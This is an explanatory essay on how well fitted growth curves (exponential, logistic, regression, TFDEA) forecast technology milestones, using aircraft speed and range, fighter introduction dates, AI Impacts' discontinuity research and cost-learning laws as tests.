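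If air speeds had kept increasing tenfold every 30 years, the 2,070 mph of 1965 would have become 20,700 mph in 1995. Lienhard did not forecast this. He thought there was probably little motive left to increase air speeds, because starting, stopping and turning now determined how quickly a person could travel. He was right, though he was writing three years after the last official speed record. He accepted a performance measure only if engineers had clearly been trying to improve it, but the curve could not show when they would stop trying, so he had to judge that separately.

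In *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes*, Murthy and Staib (1984) presented eight forecasting models and evaluated how each performed.

### Airliner cruising speed

Airliners are a different test because they stopped getting faster before the speed record did. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a 1999 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, says that the cruising speed of propeller airliners rose from about 100 knots (115 mph) to about 300 knots over 20 years. The first jets cruised at about 450 knots at the end of the 1950s, and most of the turbofan fleet cruised at about 500 knots in the late 1990s.

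Tripling in 20 years is growth of 5.5% a year. At that rate, a speed of 450 knots in 1959 would grow to about 3,800 knots by 1998, more than seven times the actual speed. A straight line rising by 10 knots a year, the average over the propeller period, gives 840 knots, 68% too high.

The exponential does get one date right. Concorde cruised at about 1,340 mph, or 1,164 knots, and

ln(1164/450) / 0.0549 = 17.3 years

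which is 1976, the year it entered service. The match is closer than the rounded inputs deserve: if the propeller airliners had started at 90 or 110 knots instead of 100, the date would shift by about a year and a half either way. It is also of little use. The curve continues upwards from 1976, while Concorde had no successor. Someone who scored only this milestone would count the forecast as a success, and someone who scored the cruising speed of ordinary airliners would count it as a complete failure.

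### Airliner range

Range is a fairer test than speed because it kept growing. *Exploring Commercial Airplane Introduction with Multiple Regression* (Lamb, 2009) lists the range of 24 long-range airliners that entered service between 1965 and 2007. The longest range in that list rose from 9,205 km in 1965 (the Douglas DC-8-55) to 12,700 km in 1971 (the Boeing 747-200), and had not increased by 1980. The Airbus A340-200 reached 14,800 km in 1993, which was still the longest in 1998.

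An exponential curve through 9,205 km in 1965 and 12,700 km in 1980 grows by 2.1% a year and reaches 18,700 km in 1998. The logistic curve also needs a ceiling, for which we use Lamb's figure of 19,333 km, roughly half the distance around the Earth. The 1965 and 1980 figures then determine the rest of the curve.

| Curve fitted to best range, 1965–1980 | Range in 1998 (actual 14,800 km) | Year of 14,800 km (actual 1993) | Year of 17,370 km (actual 2006) |
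|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 18,700 (26% too high) | 1987 | 1995 |
| Power law, clock started 1903 | 17,400 (17% too high) | 1988 | 1998 |
| Straight line | 16,900 (14% too high) | 1989 | 2000 |
| Logistic, ceiling 19,333 km | 15,900 (8% too high) | 1991 | 2011 |
| No change | 12,700 (14% too low) | never | never |

These range forecasts are much better than the ones for speed. The logistic is two years early for the A340-200 and five years late for the Boeing 777-200LR, 26 years after the last data it used. It is this accurate because of its ceiling, which came from geography and airline economics rather than from the range figures. No comparable ceiling was available for the speed record. Even the no-change forecast is closer for 1998 than the exponential or the power law.

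The results depend on which airliners the forecaster includes. If the fit starts with the first Boeing 707 in 1958, at 3,000 miles (4,800 km), the exponential grows by 4.4% a year and reaches 28,000 km in 1998, well beyond any useful range. The logistic forecast changes less, to 17,200 km. A forecaster who stopped in 1971, just after the 747-200 appeared, would have measured growth of 5.4% a year and forecast 54,000 km for 1998, which is more than the Earth's circumference of 40,000 km.

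An exponential fitted to all seven airliners that entered service from 1965 to 1979, rather than to the best range so far, errs in the opposite direction and doesn't reach 14,800 km until the 2070s. The growth rate falls to 0.4% a year because several of the later aircraft had shorter ranges than the 747-200. The fit is also poor, with an R² of only 0.03.

### Lamb's study of long-range airliners

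Lamb did her own hold-out test with these 24 airliners, which all carry more than 100 passengers. She fitted her models to the 16 that entered service by 1996 and scored them on the eight that followed. She dated each aircraft by the year a customer first flew it, and defined range as the furthest a standard model can fly with a full payload. She had to collect the figures from many company reports and websites, and warns that some sources give the range of an empty aircraft.

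Her first model tries to predict an airliner's date from its characteristics. Lamb began with seven: passengers, range, cruising speed, fuel capacity, empty weight, take-off weight and the percentage of the structure made of composite materials (such as carbon fibre set in plastic). Cruising speed was the only one without a significant correlation with the date. The weights, fuel capacity and passenger numbers largely duplicated other variables, so she kept range and composites:

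year = 1943.482 + 2.98 × range + 0.877 × composites

with range in thousands of kilometres and composites in per cent. The R² was 0.68. For the eight later airliners the mean absolute error was 4.6 years. The largest miss was the Boeing 777-300, which the equation put in 1985 and which arrived in 1998. Lamb explains that Boeing did not originally aim it at very long routes.

The regression's error of 4.6 years is only slightly better than a constant guess would have achieved. The eight airliners all entered service within a ten-year period, and predicting 1997, the year after the fitting data ended, for every one of them would have given a mean absolute error of 4.9 years.

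Lamb then refitted the equation to all 24 airliners and applied it to three that Boeing and Airbus had announced but not yet delivered. It gave a date of about 2035 for the Boeing 787, which was planned for 2010 and entered service in 2011, and about 2026 for the Airbus A350-900, which was planned for 2013 and entered service in 2015. Composites caused most of the error. Each extra percentage point of composites adds 0.92 years to the forecast date, so Boeing's increase from 10% in its earlier 777s to 50% in a single new design, the 787, added 37 years.

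For the single-measure forecasts, Lamb fitted a straight line and a Pearl (logistic) curve to range and to composites, with the ceiling for composites set at 90%. The table gives her mean absolute errors. The no-change rows, added here for comparison, assume that every later aircraft only equals the best in the data used for fitting.

| Measure and method | First 16 airliners (fitted) | Next 8 (held out) | 3 announced aircraft |
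|---|---|---|---|
| Range, straight line | 930 km | 1,220 km | 1,180 km |
| Range, Pearl curve | 892 km | 1,392 km | 429 km |
| Range, no change | | 1,416 km | 2,365 km |
| Composites, straight line | 3.2 points | 3.5 points | 20.0 points |
| Composites, Pearl curve | 2.3 points | 8.9 points | 14.2 points |
| Composites, no change | | 3.8 points | 17.7 points |

The Pearl curve fits the first 16 airliners better than the straight line does on both measures, but it predicts the next eight worse on both, and two and a half times worse for composites. It predicts the three announced aircraft better than the line does, by a wide margin for range. However, there are only three of these aircraft, their ranges all fall between 14,815 and 15,200 km, and Lamb compared the curve with the manufacturers' plans because there were no actual results yet.

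Lamb also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to decide which models were valid. It ranks the errors by size and checks whether they tend to be too high or too low. Both range models and the straight line for composites passed, but the Pearl curve for composites failed (p = 0.017). Passing is weak evidence of a good forecast, because with only eight aircraft the test can detect only a strong tendency, and a model with huge errors passes easily if the high and low errors balance out.

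The straight line for range rises by 121 km a year, so its average error of 1,220 km on the held-out airliners is equivalent to about ten years of progress. Its dates for the leading aircraft are further off, because the line describes the average airliner rather than the best. It reaches the A340-500's range of 16,100 km in 2020 and the 777-200LR's 17,370 km in 2030, but those aircraft entered service in 2003 and 2006.

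Lamb concluded that forecasters could use growth curves and linear regression for aircraft, but with caution. The journal version of the study, *Forecasting airplane technologies* (Lamb, Daim and Anderson, 2010), is more positive about the Pearl curve, saying it "appears to provide the most intriguing and flexible forecast outlook". In Lamb's original study, however, the straight line had smaller errors on the held-out airliners than the Pearl curve did.

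## Does using several performance measures at once date new aircraft better?

Methods that use several measures have dated the first flights of new fighters to within about four to six and a half years on average, though with some benefit of hindsight. Researchers tried these methods because designers can usually raise an aircraft's speed only by giving up some range, payload or economy, so a curve fitted to speed alone misses progress on the other measures. The F-18, which first flew in 1978, is slower than the F-104 of 1954, but it carries a heavier load and needs repair less often.

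### Predicting the date from the design

In *Measuring Technological Change*, Alexander and Nelson (1972) used an engine's performance to predict when it appeared, as Lamb later did for airliners. The usual forecast predicts performance from the date. They studied 47 American turbine engines from the early 1940s to the late 1960s. At any given time engineers can build a light engine or a powerful one, and the best available combinations of weight and thrust form a curve, which moves as technology improves. With more than two measures the curve becomes a surface, and a regression can estimate both the surface and its movement. They called an engine "ahead of its time" if it appeared earlier than the regression predicted.

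The method assumes the surface keeps its shape as it moves, so a given gain in thrust always corresponds to the same number of years. Alexander and Nelson checked this by splitting their engine data into earlier and later halves, and found no statistically detectable difference between the surfaces fitted to each.

Joseph Martino, an American specialist in technological forecasting, published a regression of this kind for US fighters in 1993. He had 17 characteristics to choose from but few aircraft, and many of the characteristics rose together, so he kept only four. Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006), in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, give his equation:

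year of first flight = 1938.7 + 5.431 × speed + 4.036 × reliability + 0.002 × payload + 0.178 × missile range

Speed is the maximum Mach number, reliability is the average number of flying hours between failures, and payload is in pounds. Missile range is in miles, for missiles that can hit a target beyond the pilot's sight. The predicted date moves 5.4 years later if speed rises by Mach 1, reliability by 1.3 hours, payload by roughly 2,700 pounds, or missile range by 31 miles.

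### How TFDEA dates a design

Technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis (TFDEA) uses a method from management science for comparing an organisation with the best of its peers. TFDEA uses only the best aircraft of each year, whereas a regression describes the average one.

Suppose one aircraft flies at Mach 2 with a range of 1,000 miles and another flies at Mach 1 with a range of 3,000 miles. A half-and-half combination of the two has a speed of Mach 1.5 and a range of 2,000 miles. A new design with a speed of Mach 1.8 and a range of 2,400 miles sets no record on either measure, but it beats the combination by 20% on both. If the frontier advances by 5% a year, the design is ln(1.2)/ln(1.05) = 3.7 years ahead of it.

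For the fighters, the method works as follows.

1. The forecaster chooses the measures. Inman and colleagues used Martino's four.
2. For each aircraft, a computer looks for a weighted combination of the aircraft that had flown by then which beats it by the same factor, φ, on every measure. The weights add up to 1. If no combination beats the aircraft, it is on the frontier.
3. The forecaster freezes the frontier at the forecast date and compares the older aircraft with it again. By 1960 a combination of newer fighters beat the F-80 of 1944 by a factor of 1.68. The weighted average date of those newer fighters was 1957.2, or 13.2 years after the F-80. The frontier had therefore advanced by a factor of 1.68^(1/13.2) = 1.040 a year, or 4.0%.
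4. The forecaster averages these rates. According to Lim, Anderson and Inman (2014), in *Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in Technology Forecasting*, six fighters had fallen behind the frontier by 1960, at rates from 2.6% to 12.4% a year. The average is 6.9%.
5. The computer compares each future design with the frozen frontier. Here φ is below 1, because even the best combination of existing aircraft falls short. The forecast is

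date = average date of the combination + ln(1/φ) / ln(1 + growth rate)

For the F-15, φ is 0.30 and the combination dates from 1956, so the forecast is 1956 + ln(1/0.30)/ln(1.069) = 1974. The F-15 first flew in 1972.

That is a good forecast, but it depends heavily on the growth rate, which is an average from only six aircraft. Without the two fastest rates (the F-94 and the F-100), the average falls to 4.5% and the F-15's predicted date moves to 1984.

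### The fighter test

Inman and colleagues imagined an American defence analyst at the start of 1960 who has the specifications of seven fighters that will appear over the next 22 years. The analyst tries to predict when each will first fly, using only the fighters that flew from 1944 to 1959.

| Fighter | First flight | TFDEA forecast | Regression forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1964.0 (3.0 years early) | 1959.3 (7.8 early) |
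| F-14 | 1971 | 1977.0 (6.0 late) | 1962.6 (8.4 early) |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1978.0 (7.0 late) | 1976.3 (5.3 late) |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1974.0 (2.0 late) | 1967.6 (4.4 early) |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1971.8 (2.2 early) | 1967.8 (6.2 early) |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1976.4 (1.6 early) | 1971.8 (6.3 early) |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1977.8 (4.2 early) | 1975.1 (6.9 early) |
| Mean absolute error | | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |

TFDEA's dates were closer than the regression's for every fighter except the F-5E. The regression gave the F-4E a date that had already passed when the forecast was made, so the analyst would have known at once that it was wrong.

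However, the regression did better than its average error suggests. It put all the fighters except the F-5E in the right order, and dated each of those six between 4 and 8.5 years too early. TFDEA's forecasts were only about half a year late on average, but they put the F-14 after both the F-15 and the F-16. Inman and colleagues calculate that if TFDEA were no better than the regression, a difference in absolute error this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Their calculation treats the seven errors as independent, but the regression's errors are closer to one mistake repeated six times, because all its forecasts use the same coefficients.

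A much simpler forecast does as well as TFDEA. The analyst in this scenario knows that the fighters will appear between 1960 and 1982, and guessing the midpoint, 1971, for all of them also gives a mean absolute error of 3.7 years. The test didn't include a forecast from a single measure, so it can't show how much the other three measures helped.

It is also unclear which aircraft the regression used. Inman and colleagues say they fitted it to 19 fighters from before 1960, but Lim and colleagues list the same data as 12 fighters from before 1960 and seven from after. The published R² of 0.94 and standard error of 3.2 years imply a spread of first-flight dates that matches all 19 aircraft, from 1944 to 1982. The published equation therefore seems to have been fitted to data that included the seven fighters it was meant to predict. The forecasts in the table must come from a different equation,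 because their squared errors add up to 302, while those of the published equation add up to only 141 across all 19 aircraft. If the other equation was fitted to just the 12 earlier fighters, its five constants were estimated from 12 data points.

TFDEA's forecasts also depend on how ties are broken. For the F-14 and the F-5E, several combinations of older aircraft give the same φ but have different average dates. Lim and colleagues found that always choosing the earliest date reproduces the forecasts in the table, while always choosing the latest moves the forecasts for both fighters to 1980 and raises the mean error to 4.4 years. Without a rule for breaking ties, the result depended on which software they used.

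In *Improving Time to Market Forecasts*, Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2005) had already tried another version, which moved forward one year at a time until the growth rate allowed for the design. Its mean error was also 4.4 years, but it dated the F-14 to 1968, three years early, while the other version dated it six years late.

### Missing measures and stalled measures

Both methods dated the F-5E several years too late because it looked advanced on the four measures, which did not include range. Its designers had sacrificed range, which at 120 miles was the shortest of any fighter in the data.

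Adding range might have corrected this date, but some other characteristic will always be missing. Alexander and Mitchell (1984), in *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products*, estimated equations for milling machines, airliners and turbine engines, and concluded that omitted variables make measures built from product characteristics unreliable. More measures also require more aircraft. Martino tried a scoring model too, in which experts decide how much each characteristic matters, so that he could include more of them. It performed about as well as his regression, and he slightly preferred it. Inman and colleagues left it out of their test because any expert they asked would already know what happened after 1960. (Forecasters face a similar choice of weights when they combine AI benchmarks into one index.)

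TFDEA also tends to forecast dates that are too late when some measures improve much faster than others. To count as progress over an old aircraft, a combination of newer ones must beat it by the same factor on every measure, so the measure that has improved least limits the growth rate. But a new design's distance from the frontier is determined by the measure on which it is furthest ahead. TFDEA can therefore end up dividing the distance on the fastest-improving measure by the growth rate of the slowest.

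Airliners show how large this effect can be. Lim and colleagues applied TFDEA to 24 airliners from 1965 to 2007, using range, passenger capacity, fuel efficiency per passenger, maximum speed and cruising speed. The longest range had risen by 89% since the Douglas DC-8-55 of 1965, but the best combination of later airliners beat the DC-8-55 by only 3.7% on all five measures because speed had hardly changed. The average growth rate was about 0.2% a year, so a 1% difference in performance corresponded to nearly five years of progress.

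| Airliner | Planned date in the study | TFDEA forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787-8 | 2010 | 2008 |
| Boeing 747-8 | 2011 | 2014–2015 |
| Boeing 787-9 | 2013 | 2022–2024 |
| Airbus A350-900 | 2013 | 2020–2022 |

The ranges come from the two ways of breaking ties, which gave mean errors of 5.2 and 6.3 years. The two versions of the 787 are closely related, but their forecasts are at least 14 years apart because the 787-9 scored 3.5% better. Even so, TFDEA's date for the first 787 was far more accurate than Lamb's regression, which gave 2035.

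The growth rate also changes with the choice of measures and aircraft. In *Technology Forecasting using Data Envelopment Analysis in Stata*, Lee and Lee (2019) report average progress of 0.5% a year for 52 American fighters that first flew between 1944 and 1979, compared with 6.9% in the earlier test. They give the F-22A and the F-35A the same score, so the formula dates both to 2007. That matches their date for the F-35A but is ten years late for the F-22A. They warn that the method is less accurate when aircraft improve in ways that the chosen measures leave out.

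### Knowing the design in advance

The test used the specifications of aircraft that the United States went on to build, such as the F-15 and the F-20, so both methods had to predict only the dates. An analyst in 1960 didn't have those specifications and would have had to guess the designs first, including some that never flew.

The choice of measures also relied on hindsight. Martino selected his four partly by checking which characteristics best explained the dates of fighters up to 1982. In 1960 it was not obvious that reliability and missile range would matter so much over the next two decades, and an analyst might well have chosen top speed and maximum altitude instead.

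Air forces' requirements for fighters have kept changing. Inman and colleagues note that a model for fighters after 1982 would probably need a measure of stealth, meaning how hard an aircraft is to detect by radar. In *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, Stillion examined more than 1,450 air-to-air victories since 1965 and concluded that better sensors, weapons and communications may be making extreme speed and manoeuvrability less useful.

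A single aircraft can also break from the trend. In *Measuring technological trends*, Bongers and Torres (2014) used a regression to date American and Soviet or Russian fighters by their characteristics. American fighters were about two years ahead on average over the jet era, but the F-22 put the United States about 20 years ahead.

TFDEA has done better on a milestone that was specified in advance. In *Technological Forecasting of Supercomputer Development*, Lim, Anderson and Shott forecast that a supercomputer would reach exascale, a billion billion calculations per second, between early 2021 and late 2022. They expected either a hybrid machine, which combines ordinary processors with accelerator chips, or one built from chips with many simple cores. Frontier, a hybrid machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached exascale in May 2022, about seven years after the forecast. Governments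 had already decided that they wanted an exascale computer, so the forecasters didn't have to predict that demand.

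## Why can a curve fit the past closely and still miss the milestone?

A milestone's date can depend on events that past data don't reflect. The logistic curve fitted to the airspeed record in 1939 and the exponential fitted in 1965 both matched past data well but forecast poorly. Such errors have several causes, and more than one can affect the same forecast.

### Early data barely constrain the ceiling

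Long before the inflection point m, the term e^(−r(t−m)) in the logistic formula, y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−m))), is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and

y ≈ K·e^(r(t−m)) = (K·e^(−rm))·e^(rt)

which is an exponential with growth rate r. Early data therefore reveal r and the product K·e^(−rm), but not the ceiling K or the date m separately. If the ceiling is twice as high and the inflection point comes ln(2)/r years later, the product is unchanged. At 20% growth a year, that is a delay of only 3.5 years.

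In this invented example, two logistics have ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000. Both start at 10, and they meet again in year 10.

| Year | Ceiling 1,000 (r = 0.200) | Ceiling 10,000 (r = 0.194) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 26.7 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| 20 | 356 | 466 |
| 30 | 803 | 2,545 |
| 40 | 968 | 7,046 |

For the first ten years, the two curves stay within 1.3% of each other, although performance grows sevenfold. The higher curve reaches a milestone of 900 in year 24, and the lower one reaches it in year 34. Only the higher curve reaches 2,000, in year 28.

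Three exact measurements would be enough to tell these curves apart, but only if the technology follows a logistic, in which percentage growth falls in a straight line as performance rises. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) considers S-curves whose percentage growth stays constant up to half the ceiling, then declines. It plots four, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four are identical until performance reaches 0.25, so nobody could work out the ceiling from earlier data, even with unlimited, error-free measurements.

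In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier tested the most favourable case, in which the data are known to follow an S-curve. She generated points from an S-curve, added random errors, and refitted the curve as each new point arrived. The early fits were very bad. Even with more than 40 points, when growth had become roughly linear, the fit was still wrong. It matched the original curve only once the data began to level off.

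Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, tested how much data is needed to estimate a logistic curve's ceiling. They ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data, varying the errors and the length of the historical period. They concluded that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence as 95%. The simulated data came from true logistic curves, so neither figure accounts for the possibility that a technology is following some other curve.

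A 20% error in the ceiling can also change the forecast date a lot. In the first section's worked example, the ceiling is 450 and the wait is 37 years. Setting the ceiling 20% too high cuts the wait to 29 years, and setting it 20% too low means the curve never reaches the milestone.

The rule is hard to apply because a forecaster has to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the curve. Sandberg and colleagues report that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. A curve with that ceiling puts the technology at its halfway point, so the rule will often seem to apply when it does not.

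Forecasters have repeatedly predicted peak oil too early. Sandberg and colleagues recount that M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others kept predicting an imminent peak while production continued to rise. Oil in the ground is certainly finite, but forecasters can't work out the limit just from knowing that there is one.

### A new technology can start another S-curve

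Frontier data leave out any technology that is improving quickly but is still behind. Suppose the leading technology stands at 100 and grows by 3% a year, compounded continuously, while a newcomer stands at 10 and grows by 30%. A forecaster who fits an exponential to the frontier will expect a level of 400 in about 46 years. The newcomer takes the lead after about eight and a half years and reaches 400 after about twelve.

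Each technology may follow its own S-curve, and the frontier can keep rising if successors arrive in time. If a new technology takes over every 30 years and has ten times the ceiling of the one before, the frontier grows by an average of 7.7% a year, with slow periods in between. A logistic fitted during a slow period can describe the existing technology accurately but still get the milestone wrong, because it leaves out the next technology. An exponential fitted to the whole history avoids that error, but only if the next technology arrives on schedule.

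This happened to the land speed record in the 1960s, when vehicles pushed by jet engines replaced cars whose engines turned the wheels. AI Impacts notes that no wheel-driven car has held the record since 1964. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the record's growth at 1.8 mph a year shortly before the change and 164 mph a year after it.

The next curve is sometimes visible in a different set of data. Grace (2020), summarising AI Impacts' research, describes how aircraft overtook ships as the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete until they had enough range for the crossing. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the record-holding liners. A forecaster could not have predicted this from a curve fitted to ocean liners, but might have from records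 of aircraft speed and range. Grace also says that someone following the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump in how fast a weapon could cross the ocean when intercontinental missiles arrived.

The forecaster still has to pick the right new technology and estimate its ceiling. Modis calculates that the smoothest succession occurs when the old S-curve is about 90% complete and the new one 3% complete. At 3%, the new curve is practically exponential, so its data give almost no information about its ceiling.

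### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology advanced far more in one step than its past trend implied. It called such a step a discontinuity and measured it in years of progress:

size = (progress since the last data point / past yearly progress) − years since the last data point

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year. It stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it took only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

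The researchers counted every discontinuity of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a definite departure from it. The table gives their results for 38 trends.

| | All (10 years or more) | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
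| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The 14 large, robust discontinuities came from only ten events, because a single event can affect several trends. One was the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, which AI Impacts measures as 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message. Another was the first nuclear weapons, which it measures as about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. Other measures were smooth; for example, the rating of the best chess program had no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

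AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so these counts are not estimates of the chance of a jump in an arbitrary technology. It treats the 32% of trends with a large, robust discontinuity as a loose upper bound on that chance. It also warns that the data probably contain many minor errors. Grace would not be surprised if closer study changed the list of large, robust discontinuities by one or two, but would be surprised by a change of more than three.

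The number and size of discontinuities also depend on the curve chosen for the earlier trend. The researchers normally assumed that progress was linear or exponential and did not search for a better fit. On that assumption, two measures of British warship size had a combined total of 17 discontinuities. Fitting a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, removes all of them. It also reduces the discontinuity for the *Great Eastern*, an enormous passenger ship of 1858, from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

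A change in growth rate after a jump can affect the dates of later milestones more than the jump itself. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who adds the jump to the old trend line will still predict dates that are too late for subsequent milestones.

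The method also doesn't measure stagnation. If a measure doesn't improve for a century and then makes a century's progress at once, the formula gives a discontinuity of zero. But anyone who had forecast a milestone for the middle of that century would have been wrong by decades. The investigation is therefore evidence about progress that comes surprisingly early, not about how often trends stop, as the official airspeed record did.

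### A high R² can hide errors that accumulate

When a technology grows steadily, most of the variation in its data comes from the growth itself, which raises R². On a logarithmic scale, growth at rate g over N years contributes a variance of about g²N²/12. If performance grows by 7% a year and the typical gap between the data and the curve is 10%, R² is 0.94 after 20 years and 0.98 after 40. R² is higher for the longer series because total growth is larger, even though the curve fits the data no more closely.

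R² also doesn't show whether a gap between the data and the curve will persist. A measurement error in one year need not affect the next, but a cancelled project can lower every later value. The first section's invented measure grows by 7% a year, with lasting shocks of about 5%. Over 20 years, the best straight line through its logarithms typically misses the data by only about 6%, with an R² of about 0.98. The typical error of a 20-year forecast is 0.32 in logarithmic units, more than five times as large, because the line's slope is fitted to past shocks and can't adjust to future ones.

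Early COVID-19 forecasts show that a close fit can mislead. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* (Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues, 2020) fitted logistic curves to French case counts from 4 to 20 March 2020, leaving out different days each time. Every fit had an R² above 0.99 and a confidence interval no wider than the line on the graph. But the forecasts were much less stable without the latest days than without the earliest.

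They then replaced only the last count with a random number, with a standard deviation of 20%, and repeated this 100 times. For the United Kingdom, which was at an early stage, the resulting curves spread so widely that they showed little more than that cases were growing exponentially. The spread was smaller for Italy, where the epidemic was further along. Changing the first or a middle count made very little difference. The latest data contain most of the information about whether growth is slowing, so an error there has the greatest effect on the estimated ceiling.

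Choosing the curve that fits best does not solve the problem. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study in which Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known curves and found that measures of fit were inadequate for identifying which curve had produced the data.

### Effort and demand can change

A curve of performance against time contains a hidden assumption about effort. Suppose performance is proportional to the total amount ever spent on research, raised to the power 0.7. If that total grows by 10% a year, performance grows by 7%, and going from 100 to 400 takes 19.8 years, as in the first section's example. Now suppose that annual spending stops growing today and stays at its current level. Performance after t years is then

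100 × (1 + 0.1t)^0.7

and reaching 400 takes 62 years. Each unit of research achieves just as much as before, and the past data are the same in both cases.

The second transatlantic telegraph cable shows how much a date can depend on funding. The first cable worked for about a month in 1858 and then failed. Completing a replacement took eight years, and Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support. Cyrus Field, the businessman behind the attempts, had to keep raising money and forming new companies.

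Unusual demand can also produce a record that is a poor guide to later progress. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air. The previous record known to AI Impacts was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and carried a small payload, but it could frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Grace suggests that such a weapon may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its cargo holds, and ran at a loss for years. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

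A forecast can change how much effort people make. If people stay at home because a severe epidemic is forecast, the epidemic may be smaller than predicted. Sandberg and colleagues count such a forecast as a success, because forecasts are meant to improve decisions.

### Modis's defence of S-curves

Modis, who estimates that he has fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves to historical data, argues that the curves work when forecasters choose the right quantity to fit. He considers logistic growth a natural law for anything that multiplies and competes for a limited resource. He tells forecasters to identify a well-defined "species" and the finite "niche" it is filling. If they can't, a good fit to a large section of an S-curve may still justify using one, though with less confidence.

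Forecasters must then decide whether to fit the quantity itself or its running total. Modis would fit cumulative sales for a new product, because the market eventually fills up, but he would fit world population directly. The choice can reverse a forecast. For example, he would fit Microsoft's cumulative revenue if the company is a passing phenomenon and its quarterly revenue if it is permanent. In 2007 he preferred the cumulative version and thought Microsoft's niche could well be half full. A logistic curve rises fastest at half its ceiling, so quarterly revenue would then be near its peak and would soon fall. Instead, Microsoft's revenue has more than tripled since 2007, even after inflation.

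Modis had allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became a different species. Its move into cloud computing might qualify, but one could only say so afterwards. His reply that logistic forecasts assume "natural circumstances" has the same problem. He means the kinds of events that already occurred during the period covered by the data, which usually include new products from competitors but not a nuclear war. By this standard, the jet engine would excuse the failed speed forecast from 1939, since every earlier record-holder had piston engines, but the standard would not have helped anyone predict when the Gloster Meteor would arrive.

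In his 1992 book, excerpted in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), Modis goes further and says that deviations must be explained by how the forecaster used the model, without questioning the model's validity. If no failed forecast can count against the model, successful forecasts are only weak evidence for it. His specific error estimates are easier to test. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he notes is within the 20% margin from his simulations. He warns that fitting programs tend to place the ceiling too low, so he makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. The Nobel forecast was too low even though he had already done this.

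Modis's argument is strongest when something other than the fitted data sets the ceiling. For example, the share of adults who own a smartphone can't exceed 100%, and the limit on useful airliner range helped the logistic curve predict fairly well when later range milestones would be reached. The argument is also stronger once growth has clearly passed its inflection point, and weaker for a measure such as top speed, which doesn't multiply or fill a niche.

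Knowing the growth rate may help too, but the evidence is weak. Sandberg and colleagues ran 500 simulations, each with five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But they assumed that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The average of that range is 1, the true ceiling, so a forecaster could have got the right answer without using the data.

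Forecasters can know the ceiling of a growth curve and still be unable to date a milestone close to it. Sandberg and colleagues drew S-curves with the same ceiling that are identical up to the inflection point, but then approach the ceiling at very different speeds. A forecaster at the inflection point could know the exact ceiling but not when performance will reach 95% of it.

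## How well do these curves forecast other technologies?

The aircraft hindcasts cover only a few performance measures, and one of these, the official speed record, is awkward to use because it stopped rising. Researchers have tested fitted curves on many other technologies, mostly by forecasting the cost of making one unit of a product. In the largest of these tests, forecasts typically missed the cost by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about three after twenty. There is less evidence on how well the curves forecast physical performance, which often improves in steps and can stall for decades.

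### Moore's law and Wright's law

In this research, "Moore's law" means that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

y = B·e^(−ft)

Here y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time, f is the yearly rate at which that cost falls, and B is a constant. The curve is a declining exponential.

The main alternative is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls as a power law of cumulative production:

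y = B·x^(−w)

where x is the number of units made so far. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

A government can make solar panels cheaper sooner by buying more of them if Wright's law describes the cause of progress, but not if costs simply fall with time.

Past data rarely show which law is right, because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at rate g, then x is proportional to e^(gt), and Wright's law becomes

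y ∝ e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with f = wg. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in the 1970s.

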